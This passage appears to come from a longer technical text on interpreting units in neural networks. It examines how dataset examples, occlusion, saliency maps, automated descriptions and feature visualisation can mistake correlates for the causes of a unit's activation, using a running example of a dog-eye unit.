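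Across the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit was labelled "bullring", but longer formulas added volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, which suggested that it responded to sports fields in general. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69 per cent responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31 per cent to at least some unrelated ones.

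Their formula for another unit was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". They interpreted the unit as a detector of vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. The formula only lists objects that have rails, so a person has to guess the shared property.

A formula with a higher IoU can even suggest a cause that doesn't exist. Suppose the invented dog's snout covers 32 by 32 pixels (1,024) of the head, below the mask. "Head AND NOT snout" then covers 8,192 pixels, including all 4,096 in the mask, so its IoU is 0.5, compared with 0.44 for "head". Covering the snout would have no effect on the unit, although the formula seems to imply that the snout suppresses it. "NOT snout" shows only that the mask and the snout don't overlap.

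Later work has improved the labels in other ways. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) found formulas for several ranges of activation instead of only the highest values. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaced human labelling with a model that marks any concept the user types in. Users can then test whole objects and their parts, or add a missing concept such as vertical rails. In a scene classifier, average IoU with these automatic masks ranged from 0.21 for the lowest of five activation ranges to 0.08 for the highest, close to the results with human labels.

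In a second paper, *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), La Rosa and Gilpin gave an algorithm guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU, given certain limits on its structure. When concepts overlapped, as eyes and heads do, between 10 and 40 per cent of the formulas from beam search were not the best available. They also describe extensions by other researchers that use relative position and hierarchies of concepts. By La Rosa and Gilpin's definition, all these methods measure how well the locations of activations and concepts align, so even a perfect search would still choose the head over the eyes for the dog unit.

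### Finding the pixels that matter

Finding the region a unit responds to requires measuring how its activation changes when the pixels change. The receptive field is the outer limit of this region, but pixels within it do not all affect the activation equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, define the effective receptive field as the region whose pixels have a non-negligible effect on a unit at a given position, and they measure that effect by the gradient of the activation.

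Pixels in the middle of a unit's receptive field have more routes to the unit than pixels at the edge. If a single row of pixels passes through four layers, and each output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, the final output depends on five pixels, which have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 routes to it. The middle pixel therefore has 6/16 of the influence and each end pixel has 1/16. In a two-dimensional image, the horizontal and vertical shares multiply, so the central pixel has 36/256 of the influence, or 14 per cent, and each corner pixel has 1/256, or 0.4 per cent.

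With more layers, the pattern approaches a bell curve. For n layers of equally weighted filters, each k pixels wide and applied at every position, the full receptive field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide, while the standard deviation of the bell curve is

√(n(k² − 1)/12)

With filters three pixels wide, 20 layers give a receptive field 41 pixels wide and a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.7 pixels. With 80 layers, the figures are 161 and 7.3. The receptive field is about four times as wide, but the bell curve is only twice as wide.

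Real networks have unequal weights and ReLUs, so Luo and colleagues also measured trained ones. In a network that labels street scenes, units in the top convolutional layer had a receptive field of 505 by 505 pixels. Training widened the effective field from about 100 pixels across to 150. A circle 150 pixels wide covers 7 per cent of the receptive field.

This partly reduces the concern about entries that draw on the entire image, since most of those pixels usually have little influence. But the effective receptive field averages the effects of tiny changes over many inputs. Distant pixels may matter more in a particular photograph, and Sacha and colleagues show that many small changes can add up.

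Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, made larger changes to the images. From a set of 200,000, they took the images that most activated a unit and covered a small part of each with a patch of random pixels. The patch was 11 pixels wide and moved three pixels at a time, producing about 5,000 occluded copies of each image. They ran every copy through the network and recorded how much the unit's activation differed from its activation on the original. They plotted these differences by patch position to make a discrepancy map for each image, then centred the maps on the unit's strongest response and averaged them.

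For units in the last convolutional stage of a network trained on scenes, the average region was 72 pixels wide, while the full receptive field was 195 pixels wide. In an early layer, the two widths were almost equal, at 18 and 19 pixels.

Occlusion would help with the invented dog unit. Patches over the eyes would lower its activation and patches over the rest of the head would not, so the map for a single photograph would show two spots, one at each eye. The average over many photographs could be less clear, because the eyes would not always be at the same distance from the strongest response. Overdetermination could also cause occlusion to miss the eyes. If either eye is enough to make the unit fire, a patch 11 pixels wide would not change the activation, because it cannot cover one whole eye, let alone both. The map would then be blank although the unit depends entirely on eyes.

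Gradient attribution takes less computation than occlusion because a single gradient calculation gives every pixel in the photograph a score. However, if the activation has saturated, or levelled off, the gradient can be near zero even though removing the whole feature would have a large effect. Researchers have proposed many variants to deal with this and to make the maps less noisy.

Some of the variants hardly depend on the network they are meant to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) checked whether the maps changed when they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and when they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. The tests used class scores, but the same methods can be applied to a unit. Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer.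 Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients while working back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same when the weights were random, and resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a neural network.

Other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, which sum the gradients over a series of versions of the image, the outline of a bird remained visible even after the weights in several layers were randomised. But the map no longer matched the original in which pixels it marked as raising the score and which as lowering it. So a heatmap can trace a dog's eyes simply because eyes have strong edges. Passing the tests shows that a map depends on what the network has learned, but not that it highlights the right region.

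### From the region to the property

Even a perfect map of the region does not show what the unit detects there. Covering an eye with a random patch removes its colour, outline, texture and identity all at once. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues found the region by experiment, but relied on examples to identify the property. They showed people the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly, cropped to the active regions, and asked for a common theme, which could be anything from "car" to "blue" or "vertical lines". They did not try to separate the properties by further edits.

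*Feature Accentuation* (2024) introduces a method that tries to show the property directly. It is a form of feature visualisation that starts from a photograph instead of random noise and exaggerates whatever activates the unit. In simplified notation, the program looks for

x* = argmax [f(τ(x)) − λ‖g(τ(x)) − g(τ(x₀))‖]

Here x₀ is the photograph, x is the altered image, and f and λ mean the same as in ordinary feature visualisation. The symbol τ (tau) is a random crop with added noise, the same for both images, and the program averages over 16 of these at each step. The function g gives all the activations in a chosen layer. The second term therefore penalises changes that make the network process the altered image differently from the photograph.

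If λ is too small, the whole picture changes, and if it is too large, almost nothing does. Penalising differences between pixels produces faint patterns all over the image, while penalising differences at a late layer introduces objects that were not there. Using an early layer gives the most useful results, strengthening details already in the photograph. When a network classified a picture of a barber's shop as a truck, accentuating "truck" suggested that it had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the truck's side.

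The paper warns that its own method can mislead. When the program accentuated the classes that a photograph of an iguana suppressed most, it added features of a school bus to the iguana. A viewer could easily think the network had detected something like a school bus in the original, but it had not. A viewer could also overlook a feature that the network did detect, because an image that already shows a feature perfectly has nothing to exaggerate and will not change. The changes in an image are therefore a poor guide to where the network detected a feature.

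The proposed remedy is to show the changes only in the parts of the original photograph that an attribution map marks as important. The map's scale comes from many images, so a picture without the feature can stay unmarked instead of having slight traces of it amplified. This helps with the iguana, but the result then depends on the attribution map, which may have the faults that Adebayo and colleagues found.

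There is better evidence that the network processes accentuated images normally. Across the network's layers, their activations correlated more closely with those of natural images of the same class than the natural images' activations correlated with each other. This was not true of ordinary feature visualisations. People also predicted activations slightly better with accentuated images than with dataset examples. But if accentuation makes a dog's eyes darker, rounder and shinier, the higher activation is the effect of all three changes together, so it doesn't show which of them the unit needed.

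### Testing one property at a time

A recent study of language models indicates how misleading an effect at the right place can be. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asked whether a model, when explaining an answer, uses the information that led to that answer. The prompts included a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, so the cause of many answers was known. Eftekharizadeh then looked for signs that the model used the identity of the suggested option when it explained its choice.

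In the most promising case, a direction in the model's activations predicted the suggested option very well. Changing the activations along this direction clearly affected the explanation, and did so more than changing them along a comparable random direction. But Eftekharizadeh also scrambled the labels for which option the prompt had suggested, then fitted another direction by the same procedure. That direction carried no information about the option, yet changing the activations along it reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. Most of the effect is therefore not evidence that the model used the option's identity.

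The experiment concerned explanations in text, so its percentages do not carry over to image units, but the same reasoning applies. A test of whether a unit needs eyes should include edits to the same part of the image that either change other properties while leaving the eyes recognisable, or remove the eyes while keeping those properties. The table gives the expected results for three hypothetical units with the same occlusion map.

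| Edit at the position of the eyes | Unit driven by dark colour | Unit driven by round outlines | Unit driven by eyes of any colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover them with tan fur | falls | falls | falls |
| Replace them with dark round buttons | no change | no change | falls |
| Replace them with dark squares | no change | falls | falls |
| Make them pale but keep their shape | falls | no change | no change |

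Covering the eyes cannot distinguish the three units, but the other edits can. The edits should also change the pixels by similar amounts, because if one is drastic and another barely visible, a difference between their effects may have nothing to do with eyes. Eftekharizadeh found that interventions designed to be equal in strength could still differ in size.

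## What strongly activating dataset examples can show

Researchers often name a unit without editing anything, by looking at the images that activate it most. When they call a unit a dog head detector on this basis, the argument runs as follows:

1. The images that activate the unit most all show a dog's head.
2. Dogs' heads are rare among the other images.
3. Therefore, dogs' heads cause the unit to fire.

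If the nine images that most strongly activate a unit all show a dog's head, that is good evidence of some connection between the unit's activation and dogs. Suppose 5 per cent of the images in the dataset show a dog's head. If the activation had no connection with dogs, the probability that all nine would show one is 0.05⁹, or about one in 500 billion.

But a feature that only correlates with the cause can also pass this test. Suppose 97 per cent of the dogs' heads have visible eyes. If a unit responds equally to all heads, whether or not their eyes are visible, the probability that its nine top examples all show eyes is 0.97⁹, or 76 per cent. If the unit depends on eyes, the probability is 100 per cent, which is only 1.3 times as high. Someone would have to look at 99 randomly chosen heads to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one without visible eyes.

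Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) point out in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that the image patches where a sparse autoencoder unit is most active often occur alongside the cause of its activity without being the cause. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any one input. Each number is the output of one unit, which papers usually call a feature. One unit, for roaring faces, needed eyes and a nose to appear together, and an open mouth alone was not enough.

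The second weakness is that the examples were selected because they activate the unit strongly. If 5 per cent of 50,000 images show a dog's head, there are 2,500 heads, and the nine top examples don't show how the unit responds to the other 2,491. This selection also makes weak causes look stronger than they are. Suppose a dog's eyes add 10 to a unit's activation and grass adds 1. If 200 of 2,000 images with eyes also show grass, those 200 have an activation of 11 and the rest have 10. All nine top examples then show a dog on grass, although grass contributes only one eleventh of the activation.

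Finally, the viewer chooses the description after seeing the images. Nine photographs of dogs' heads may also share fur, a blurred background and an animal facing the camera. The photographs don't determine which of these shared features the unit should be named after.

### Neuron 221 in BERT

In the best-known demonstration of these problems, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a language model. The top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Those from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In those from novels, characters took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Each set suggested a clear interpretation of the neuron,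 but the three sets had nothing obvious in common.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues examined more neurons, using 164,246 sentences from Quora, 58,645 from the question-answering dataset, 203,736 from elsewhere in Wikipedia and 198,085 from novels. Two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or chosen at random.

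Some of the top examples came from random directions instead of neurons. A random direction gives each neuron in the layer a random weight, and sentences are ranked by the weighted sum of the neurons' activations.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
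| Highest value along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The top sentences did resemble one another, since patterns were much rarer in random draws. But directions that researchers picked at random produced patterns as often as neurons did, and there is no reason to expect training to have given those directions a special meaning. The pattern also depended on the collection, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

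Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and give three explanations for it:

- **Each collection covers a narrow slice of language.** A simple classifier could tell accurately which collection a sentence came from by using BERT's 768 numbers. The top sentences for one neuron therefore come from different regions of BERT's representation in each collection, even when their activations are similar.
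- **Sentences with similar meanings have similar activations.** The sentences at the extreme of any direction are often close neighbours, so they share a topic. The topic may belong to that neighbourhood without becoming more common as the neuron's activation rises.
- **People see patterns too readily.** One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set on average, while another found 1.6.

Some connections between words and neurons did hold across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether each of 915 common words and word fragments became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, but this is still far more than chance would produce in all four.

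The experiment did not include images, though the first two explanations could apply to them. A unit that responds to pairs of dark round spots might have dogs' faces as its top examples in ImageNet and car headlamps in a collection of street scenes. Looking at both collections would show that the unit is not specific to either object.

### Descriptions written by language models

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of units, too many for people to read examples for each one. Researchers therefore have a language model describe each unit from its top examples, then have a model use the description to predict which other texts activate the unit. Kim, Lee and colleagues (*DECODE*, 2026) note that different models often give contradictory explanations of the same unit, and that different scores can conflict for the same explanation. Their software treats agreement between explanations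 as a sign of reliability, but they acknowledge that agreement may reflect shared biases. Three models shown the same nine dogs' heads, for example, could all name the same thing that correlates with the unit's firing without causing it.

High scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. In the largest model, descriptions of the autoencoders' units predicted activations about as well for the random copies as for the trained original. The gap was wider in small models. Units from the random copies tended to fire on one or a few particular words.

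Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. The average description score was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders and 0.88 for the others. These two studies show that an accurate description is poor evidence that training taught the network to detect what the description names. They don't show that the descriptions name the wrong cause, since a word may cause a unit in a random network to fire.

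A third study, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), tested directly whether descriptions named correlates rather than causes of a unit's firing. It began with units that fired much more on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. These units might respond to reasoning itself, or only to words that often accompany it, such as "wait" or "therefore". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 units with the largest difference and found the words that most activated each one. They then inserted a few of those words into ordinary text. This raised the activation of 45 to 90 per cent of the units at least slightly, depending on the combination.

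A language model then tested 248 of the remaining units. It wrote text that matched a suspected pattern but contained no reasoning, and it paraphrased reasoning passages to keep the meaning while changing the wording. Some of the texts without reasoning activated the units, some of the paraphrases did not, and none of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning unit. The criteria are strict, and the model had up to ten attempts at each unit, so reasoning may still contribute to some of these activations, but "fires on reasoning" did not adequately describe any of the units.

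Top examples can also conceal a unit's failure to fire on similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated a unit and asked for ten similar ones. They gave it no description of the unit, so a bad description could not explain a failure to fire. Of 1,347 units with high description scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. In a blind comparison, people rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a unit as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the texts that did activate it. Most units fired on more than half of the new texts, but for the other 82, the pattern people saw in the examples was not enough to make the unit fire reliably.

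### Scoring a description on all inputs

When people judge whether a description fits a unit's top examples, they measure only recall, which is, of the inputs that make the unit fire, the share that fit the description. Oikarinen and colleagues show that most ways of scoring a description compare the unit's activation on every input with a record of whether the description fits that input. The two checks that intersection over union (IoU) passed both work by changing that record.

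The missing-labels test randomly removes half of the inputs that the description fits, which makes it too specific. The extra-labels test randomly adds as many wrong inputs as there were right ones, which makes it too generic. For a description that originally fits the unit perfectly, three common scores change as follows:

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
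| Missing half its labels | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| With as many wrong labels as right ones | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A score passed if it fell for more than 90 per cent of units in both tests, with both real and simulated units. Besides IoU, the scores that passed were Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision–recall curve. Recall failed because it never fell in the extra-labels test, and precision failed because it fell only 46 per cent of the time for real units in the missing-labels test.

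Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the description correctly predicts whether the unit fires, failed both tests because most units rarely fire. If a unit fires on 50 of 50,000 images, a description that fits those 50 and 50 others is wrong for half the images it fits, but its accuracy is still 99.9 per cent.

A good score can still fail if researchers choose the inputs badly. As a shortcut, they often use half top examples and half random inputs. When Oikarinen and colleagues calculated correlation from 25 of each, correlation no longer passed the extra-labels test. If dogs' heads appear in 2 per cent of images, a random sample of 25 will contain an average of 0.5 images with a dog's head, so it will seldom include one that does not activate the unit.

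"Dog's head" is too generic a description of the dog unit if the unit fires only when eyes are visible, since the description also fits heads with hidden eyes. If the unit fires on the eyes of cats and people too, "dog's eyes" is too specific. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a correlate as a description that is too generic, because all the top examples share the feature but other inputs with that feature don't make the unit fire.

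This exposes a correlate only if the dataset includes images that show it without the cause. If eyes and heads always appear together, the two descriptions fit the same images, and no score based on which images they fit can separate them. Even in the earlier example of 1,000 images, where twenty show one feature without the other, "head outline" has an IoU of 0.96 for a unit that depends only on eyes. A score can easily pass the extra-labels test and still barely distinguish these two descriptions, because the test doubles the number of images a description fits, whereas replacing "eyes" with "head outline" changes only 2 per cent of the labels.

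Errors in labelling can easily hide such a small difference. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that paid raters were wrong about 13 per cent of the time when asked whether an image showed a given concept. They estimated that labelling a whole dataset for one unit and one description, with three raters per image, would cost about $600. To reduce the cost, they mostly chose images that activated the unit strongly and that another model classified as fitting the description. This achieved the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the labels.

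Their method is efficient for estimating an overall correlation but not for finding mismatches. Suppose the unit fires on 1 per cent of images and the description also fits 1 per cent. Their formula then makes an image that meets both conditions 99 times as likely to be chosen as an image that meets only one.

### What examples can refute

A claim about what a unit always needs, or what is always enough to make it fire, can fail on a single photograph. The useful photographs are mismatched cases, which show one of the suspected causes without the other:

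| Photograph | If the unit fires | If the unit stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Dog's head with hair hanging over its eyes | Visible eyes are not necessary | The rest of the head is not sufficient |
| Dog's eyes seen through a gap in a fence, with the head outline hidden | The head outline is not necessary | Eyes are not sufficient |

These refutations hold no matter how often eyes and heads occur together elsewhere in the dataset. It is less certain which claim should replace the refuted one. If the unit does not fire on the shaggy dog, the missing eyes may be the reason, but the long hair might also have lowered the activation. An image of a sleeping dog with short hair would help distinguish these explanations.

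Ranking images by activation will not find the silent cases, because they sit at the bottom among hundreds of thousands of unrelated pictures. Researchers have to search by content instead, collecting images of heads without visible eyes and checking the unit's activation for each. Random images work poorly for this because they rarely resemble the top examples. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found that automatic descriptions of autoencoder units tend to be too broad, and that sentences similar to the activating ones reveal this better than random sentences do.

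Images from the middle of the activation range are useful too. If eyes and a head outline each contribute half of a unit's activation, heads without eyes will be in the middle, and the nine top examples will never include one. Some recent studies of language models sample more widely. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used up to ten top examples, plus five from each quarter of the range of non-zero activations, to write descriptions of units. It tested the descriptions on examples from all four quarters, random texts on which the unit did not fire, and harder texts on which the unit did not fire but a similar one did.

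A second dataset helps most when eyes and heads appear together less often in it, as they might in photographs of dogs taken from behind or in close-ups of eyes. If "dog's head" describes the top examples in both datasets, the second supports that description, because its top examples could have contradicted it. A second collection of pet portraits would add little, since almost every head in it would also have visible eyes.

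### When observation alone would be enough

Under some conditions, researchers could measure the effect of eyes without editing a single image. They would compare images with and without eyes that are alike in every other relevant way, then average the differences. Pearl and others write this as an adjustment formula:

effect of eyes = Σₕ P(h) × [average activation with eyes and h − average activation without eyes but with h]

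Here h is a combination of the other features, such as a head outline with a snout but no ears, and P(h) is the share of images that have it. The sum covers all the combinations. In the 1,000-image example, this gives an effect of zero for the unit that depends only on head outlines, whereas the simple comparison gave 0.96. For the formula to give the right answer in general, four conditions must hold:

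- The features in h include everything that affects the activation and tends to appear or disappear with the eyes.
- Every combination h occurs in some images with eyes and in some without.
- The labels are accurate, and "without eyes" means the same kind of change throughout, or several kinds with the same effect.
- The choice of images does not depend on the unit's activation.

A set of top examples breaks the last condition by design. A whole dataset can meet it, and an artificial unit has no hidden influences from outside the image. The first two conditions are hard to meet together, because adding features to h makes it less likely that an important one is missing but increases the number of combinations the dataset must cover. Ten features that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations, and each must occur with and without eyes, making 2,048 kinds of image. A dataset with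 2,500 dogs' heads would have little more than one per kind even if they were evenly spread, and some kinds, such as a bare pair of eyes with no head, hardly occur in photographs.

Neighbouring video frames could sometimes supply a much closer comparison. If a dog blinks, two frames may show the same head, fur, background and light, with the eyes open in one and closed in the other. A consistent difference in activation across many such pairs would be strong evidence that open eyes affect the unit, even though nobody edited the images.

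## Whether optimised images separate causes from correlates

*Feature Visualization* claims that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely correlate with them. The claim is appealing because suitable pairs of photographs are rare, and a feature visualisation does not depend on which photographs exist. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* repeated the claim almost word for word in 2025.

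The 2017 article gives little argument that optimised images separate causes from correlates, but one follows from how the method works. An optimiser starts from random noise, where eyes, snouts and fur have no connection to each other, and changes the pixels only in ways that raise the unit's activation. If the unit ignores fur, adding fur doesn't raise the activation, so fur should not appear, and whatever does appear should be there because the unit responds to it.

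### Four pairs of pictures

*Feature Visualization* illustrates the claim with four units from mixed4a, a layer near the middle of InceptionV1. It sets each unit's dataset examples beside an optimised image, with a caption such as "Animal faces—or snouts?" The last column of the table suggests photographs that could help answer each question.

| Unit | Dataset examples suggest | Optimised image suggests | Photographs that could decide |
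|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | baseballs | stripes | striped shirts, or a ball without stitching |
| 240 | animal faces | snouts | faces with the snout hidden |
| 453 | clouds | fluffiness | cotton wool, or thin streaky clouds |
| 492 | buildings | sky | empty sky, or buildings in front of a hillside |

In the first three pairs, the optimised image narrows the explanation to a part or property of the object in the photographs. In the fourth, it points to something behind the object. But the captions present these explanations as questions, and the article does not test them by, for example, hiding a snout or removing a building. The pairs therefore show only that optimised images can suggest different causes from those the photographs suggest.

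Optimisation is a kind of intervention, since the program changes the pixels and the activation rises. But like accentuation, it changes many things at once, so the rise does not show which changes caused it. The causal claim therefore depends on the argument that the optimiser adds only what helps raise the activation.

### Noise that makes a unit fire

*Feature Visualization* calls the noise that comes from unconstrained optimisation a "neural network optical illusion". Optimising for long enough tends to reveal some of what the unit genuinely detects, but the noise still dominates the image.

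"Feature Visualization" does not fully explain where the noise comes from, but it traces part of the problem to layers that skip positions. Suppose a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it covers pixels 3 and 5 twice but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. If all the weights are equal, the gradient is twice as large at every second pixel along the row. In two dimensions, a pixel can have one, two or four routes to the layer's output, and each optimisation step adds the resulting uneven grid to the image.

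Some patterns in optimised images are causes by the interventionist definition, because adding them to an image raises the unit's activation. But photographs hardly ever contain these patterns, so the patterns cannot explain why the unit fires on photographs of dogs.

Optimised images and photographs may produce similar responses in different ways. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes images made by adding sparse marks to a white canvas until an encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, represented them as similar to a target. Gradually blending the white canvas into the marked one generally raised the similarity, but blending the marked canvas into a real photograph of the target often made it drop sharply before it recovered. This drop suggests that the marks are not just a faint version of what the encoder responds to in the photograph. The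 experiment measured whole representations, so it does not show how often single units behave this way.

### The regularisation dilemma

To remove the noise, researchers regularise the search, constraining it to favour more natural images. *Feature Visualization* arranges the options on a spectrum from weak to strong regularisation. Unconstrained optimisation is at the weak end, followed in order by penalties on fine detail, random shifts and rotations of the image at every step, and learned priors, which are models of what natural images look like. Dataset examples are at the strong end because they limit the search to existing photographs.

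The article also notes that weak regularisation avoids misleading correlations but has less connection to real use, while strong regularisation gives more realistic images "at risk of misleading correlations". It therefore limits its own causal claim to weakly regularised images, which are the hardest to relate to photographs.

The earlier example of 1,000 images, where 480 show both eyes and a head outline but only 5 show eyes alone, illustrates why correlates return. Imagine a program that can draw eyes, an outline, both or neither. In one version, it pays a cost of 0.1 for each feature it draws. In another, it uses a learned prior and maximises

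f(x) + λ log p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the 1,000 images that have the same combination of features as x, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is 0.1. For the unit that depends only on eyes, the penalty per feature gives eyes alone a score of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and eyes with an outline a score of 0.8, so the program draws only eyes. With the learned prior, eyes alone score 1 + 0.1 × log 0.005 ≈ 0.47 and eyes with an outline score 1 + 0.1 × log 0.48 ≈ 0.93, so the program adds the outline even though the outline doesn't affect the unit.

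| Unit | Image with a cost per feature | Image with a learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| E (eyes only) | eyes | eyes and outline |
| H (outline only) | outline | eyes and outline |
| E·H (needs both) | eyes and outline | eyes and outline |
| max(E,H) (either is enough) | eyes or outline, not both | eyes and outline |
| (E+H)/2 (each adds half) | eyes and outline | eyes and outline |

With a fixed penalty per feature, the optimised images distinguish E from H, as expected from the causal argument. They do not distinguish E·H from (E+H)/2, and the image for max(E,H) looks the same as the image for either E or H. With the learned prior, all five units get the same picture, so that picture is no more informative than nine photographs of dogs' heads. The middle column is also a best case, because real penalties apply to pixels, and no program can apply a fixed penalty for drawing "eyes".

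Even simple penalties influence what appears in an optimised image. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that every penalty acts as a hidden prior. If f(x) is the unit's activation and R(x) is a penalty with weight λ, maximising f(x) − λR(x) gives the same image as maximising exp(f(x)) × exp(−λR(x)), and the second factor gives images with a low penalty a higher prior probability. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, for example, amounts to assuming that images are smooth. It suppresses real edges as well as noise, so the visualisation of a unit that responds to fine fur might show hardly any fur.

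*DEXTER* (2025) presents a method near the strong end of the spectrum. It adjusts a text prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion so that the resulting image activates the chosen neurons as strongly as possible. Stable Diffusion learned from pictures in which dogs' eyes nearly always appear with the rest of the head, so a prompt that produces the eyes will tend to produce the head too.

A viewer cannot always tell whether such an addition came from the prior or from the network. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes images optimised for directions in a network's activations that represent concepts such as "boat" and "horse". Some directions were based on a classifier and others on segmentation, which marks the pixels belonging to an object. The classifier-based directions gave images with more water around boats, more road around cars and more grass or hay around horses than the segmentation-based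 ones.

Water correlates with boats in photographs, and the classifier-based direction seems to have picked up that correlation. If so, water itself raises the value along that direction, and the optimised image correctly includes it. A learned prior could have added the water even if the direction ignored it, but the program used random transformations of the image instead, which makes this interpretation more plausible.

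### Unit 143 and the stray eyes

A single optimised image gives a viewer little chance to notice that one of its features is unnecessary. *Feature Visualization* therefore made several images for the same unit and rewarded them for being different. For each image, the program calculates a table called a Gram matrix, whose entry for channels i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σ (activation of channel i at a position) × (activation of channel j at the same position)

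The sum covers all positions, so the table records which channels respond in the same places but not where those places are. The program then adds up the cosine similarities between the tables for each pair of images and uses the negative of the total as a diversity term. It maximises this term together with the unit's activation.

For unit 143 in mixed4a, the ordinary optimised image shows two eyes and only downward-curving edges, which suggests the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse images have no eyes, and one has upward-curving edges. The article concludes that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The dataset examples support this, since they include a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

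The eyeless images and the spoon show that the unit can fire without eyes, but eyes could still increase its activation. Suppose fur adds 8 to the activation and eyes add 2. The image that activates the unit most would then include eyes, images with fur but no eyes would still activate it strongly, and a spoon that looked like fur could be among the dataset examples.

The case also complicates the claim that optimised images contain only what causes a unit to fire. Either the eyes in the first image are a cause and "fur texture" is an incomplete description, or they are not a cause and the image includes something irrelevant. Painting over the eyes and measuring the activation again would help show which is true.

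The article warns that the diversity term can add irrelevant features, such as eyes, because it rewards differences between the images. Suppose two images have a similarity of 0.9, and drawing eyes in one lowers it to 0.7. The diversity term rises by 0.4, because the sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. The program may then draw the eyes even if they don't affect the unit's activation.

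In a diverse set of optimised images, a missing feature is better evidence than a present one. If an image without eyes activates the unit strongly, eyes are not necessary for that level of activation. If an image has eyes, the optimiser may have added them only to make it different from the others.

### Comparing paths through the network

Even an image with recognisable features might activate a unit in an unusual way. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this by comparing activations in the layers before a unit. They used the 2017 method to visualise units in the last layer of InceptionV1. Each of these units represents one class, so it is clear what it should respond to. If a visualisation of the cat unit activates it in the same way as a photograph of a cat, both images should activate many of the same units in earlier layers, such as one that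 responds to paws.

For each layer, Geirhos and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which ranks the activations from lowest to highest for each of two images and measures how well the rankings agree. They made three comparisons: between photographs of the same class, between photographs of different classes, and between visualisations and photographs of the same class. They then rescaled the third result using the other two:

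path similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) ÷ (r_same − r_diff)

Path similarity is 1 when visualisations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 when visualisations resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do. If the correlations were 0.50 between photographs of the same class, 0.30 between photographs of different classes and 0.32 between visualisations and photographs of their class, the path similarity would be (0.32 − 0.30) ÷ (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1.

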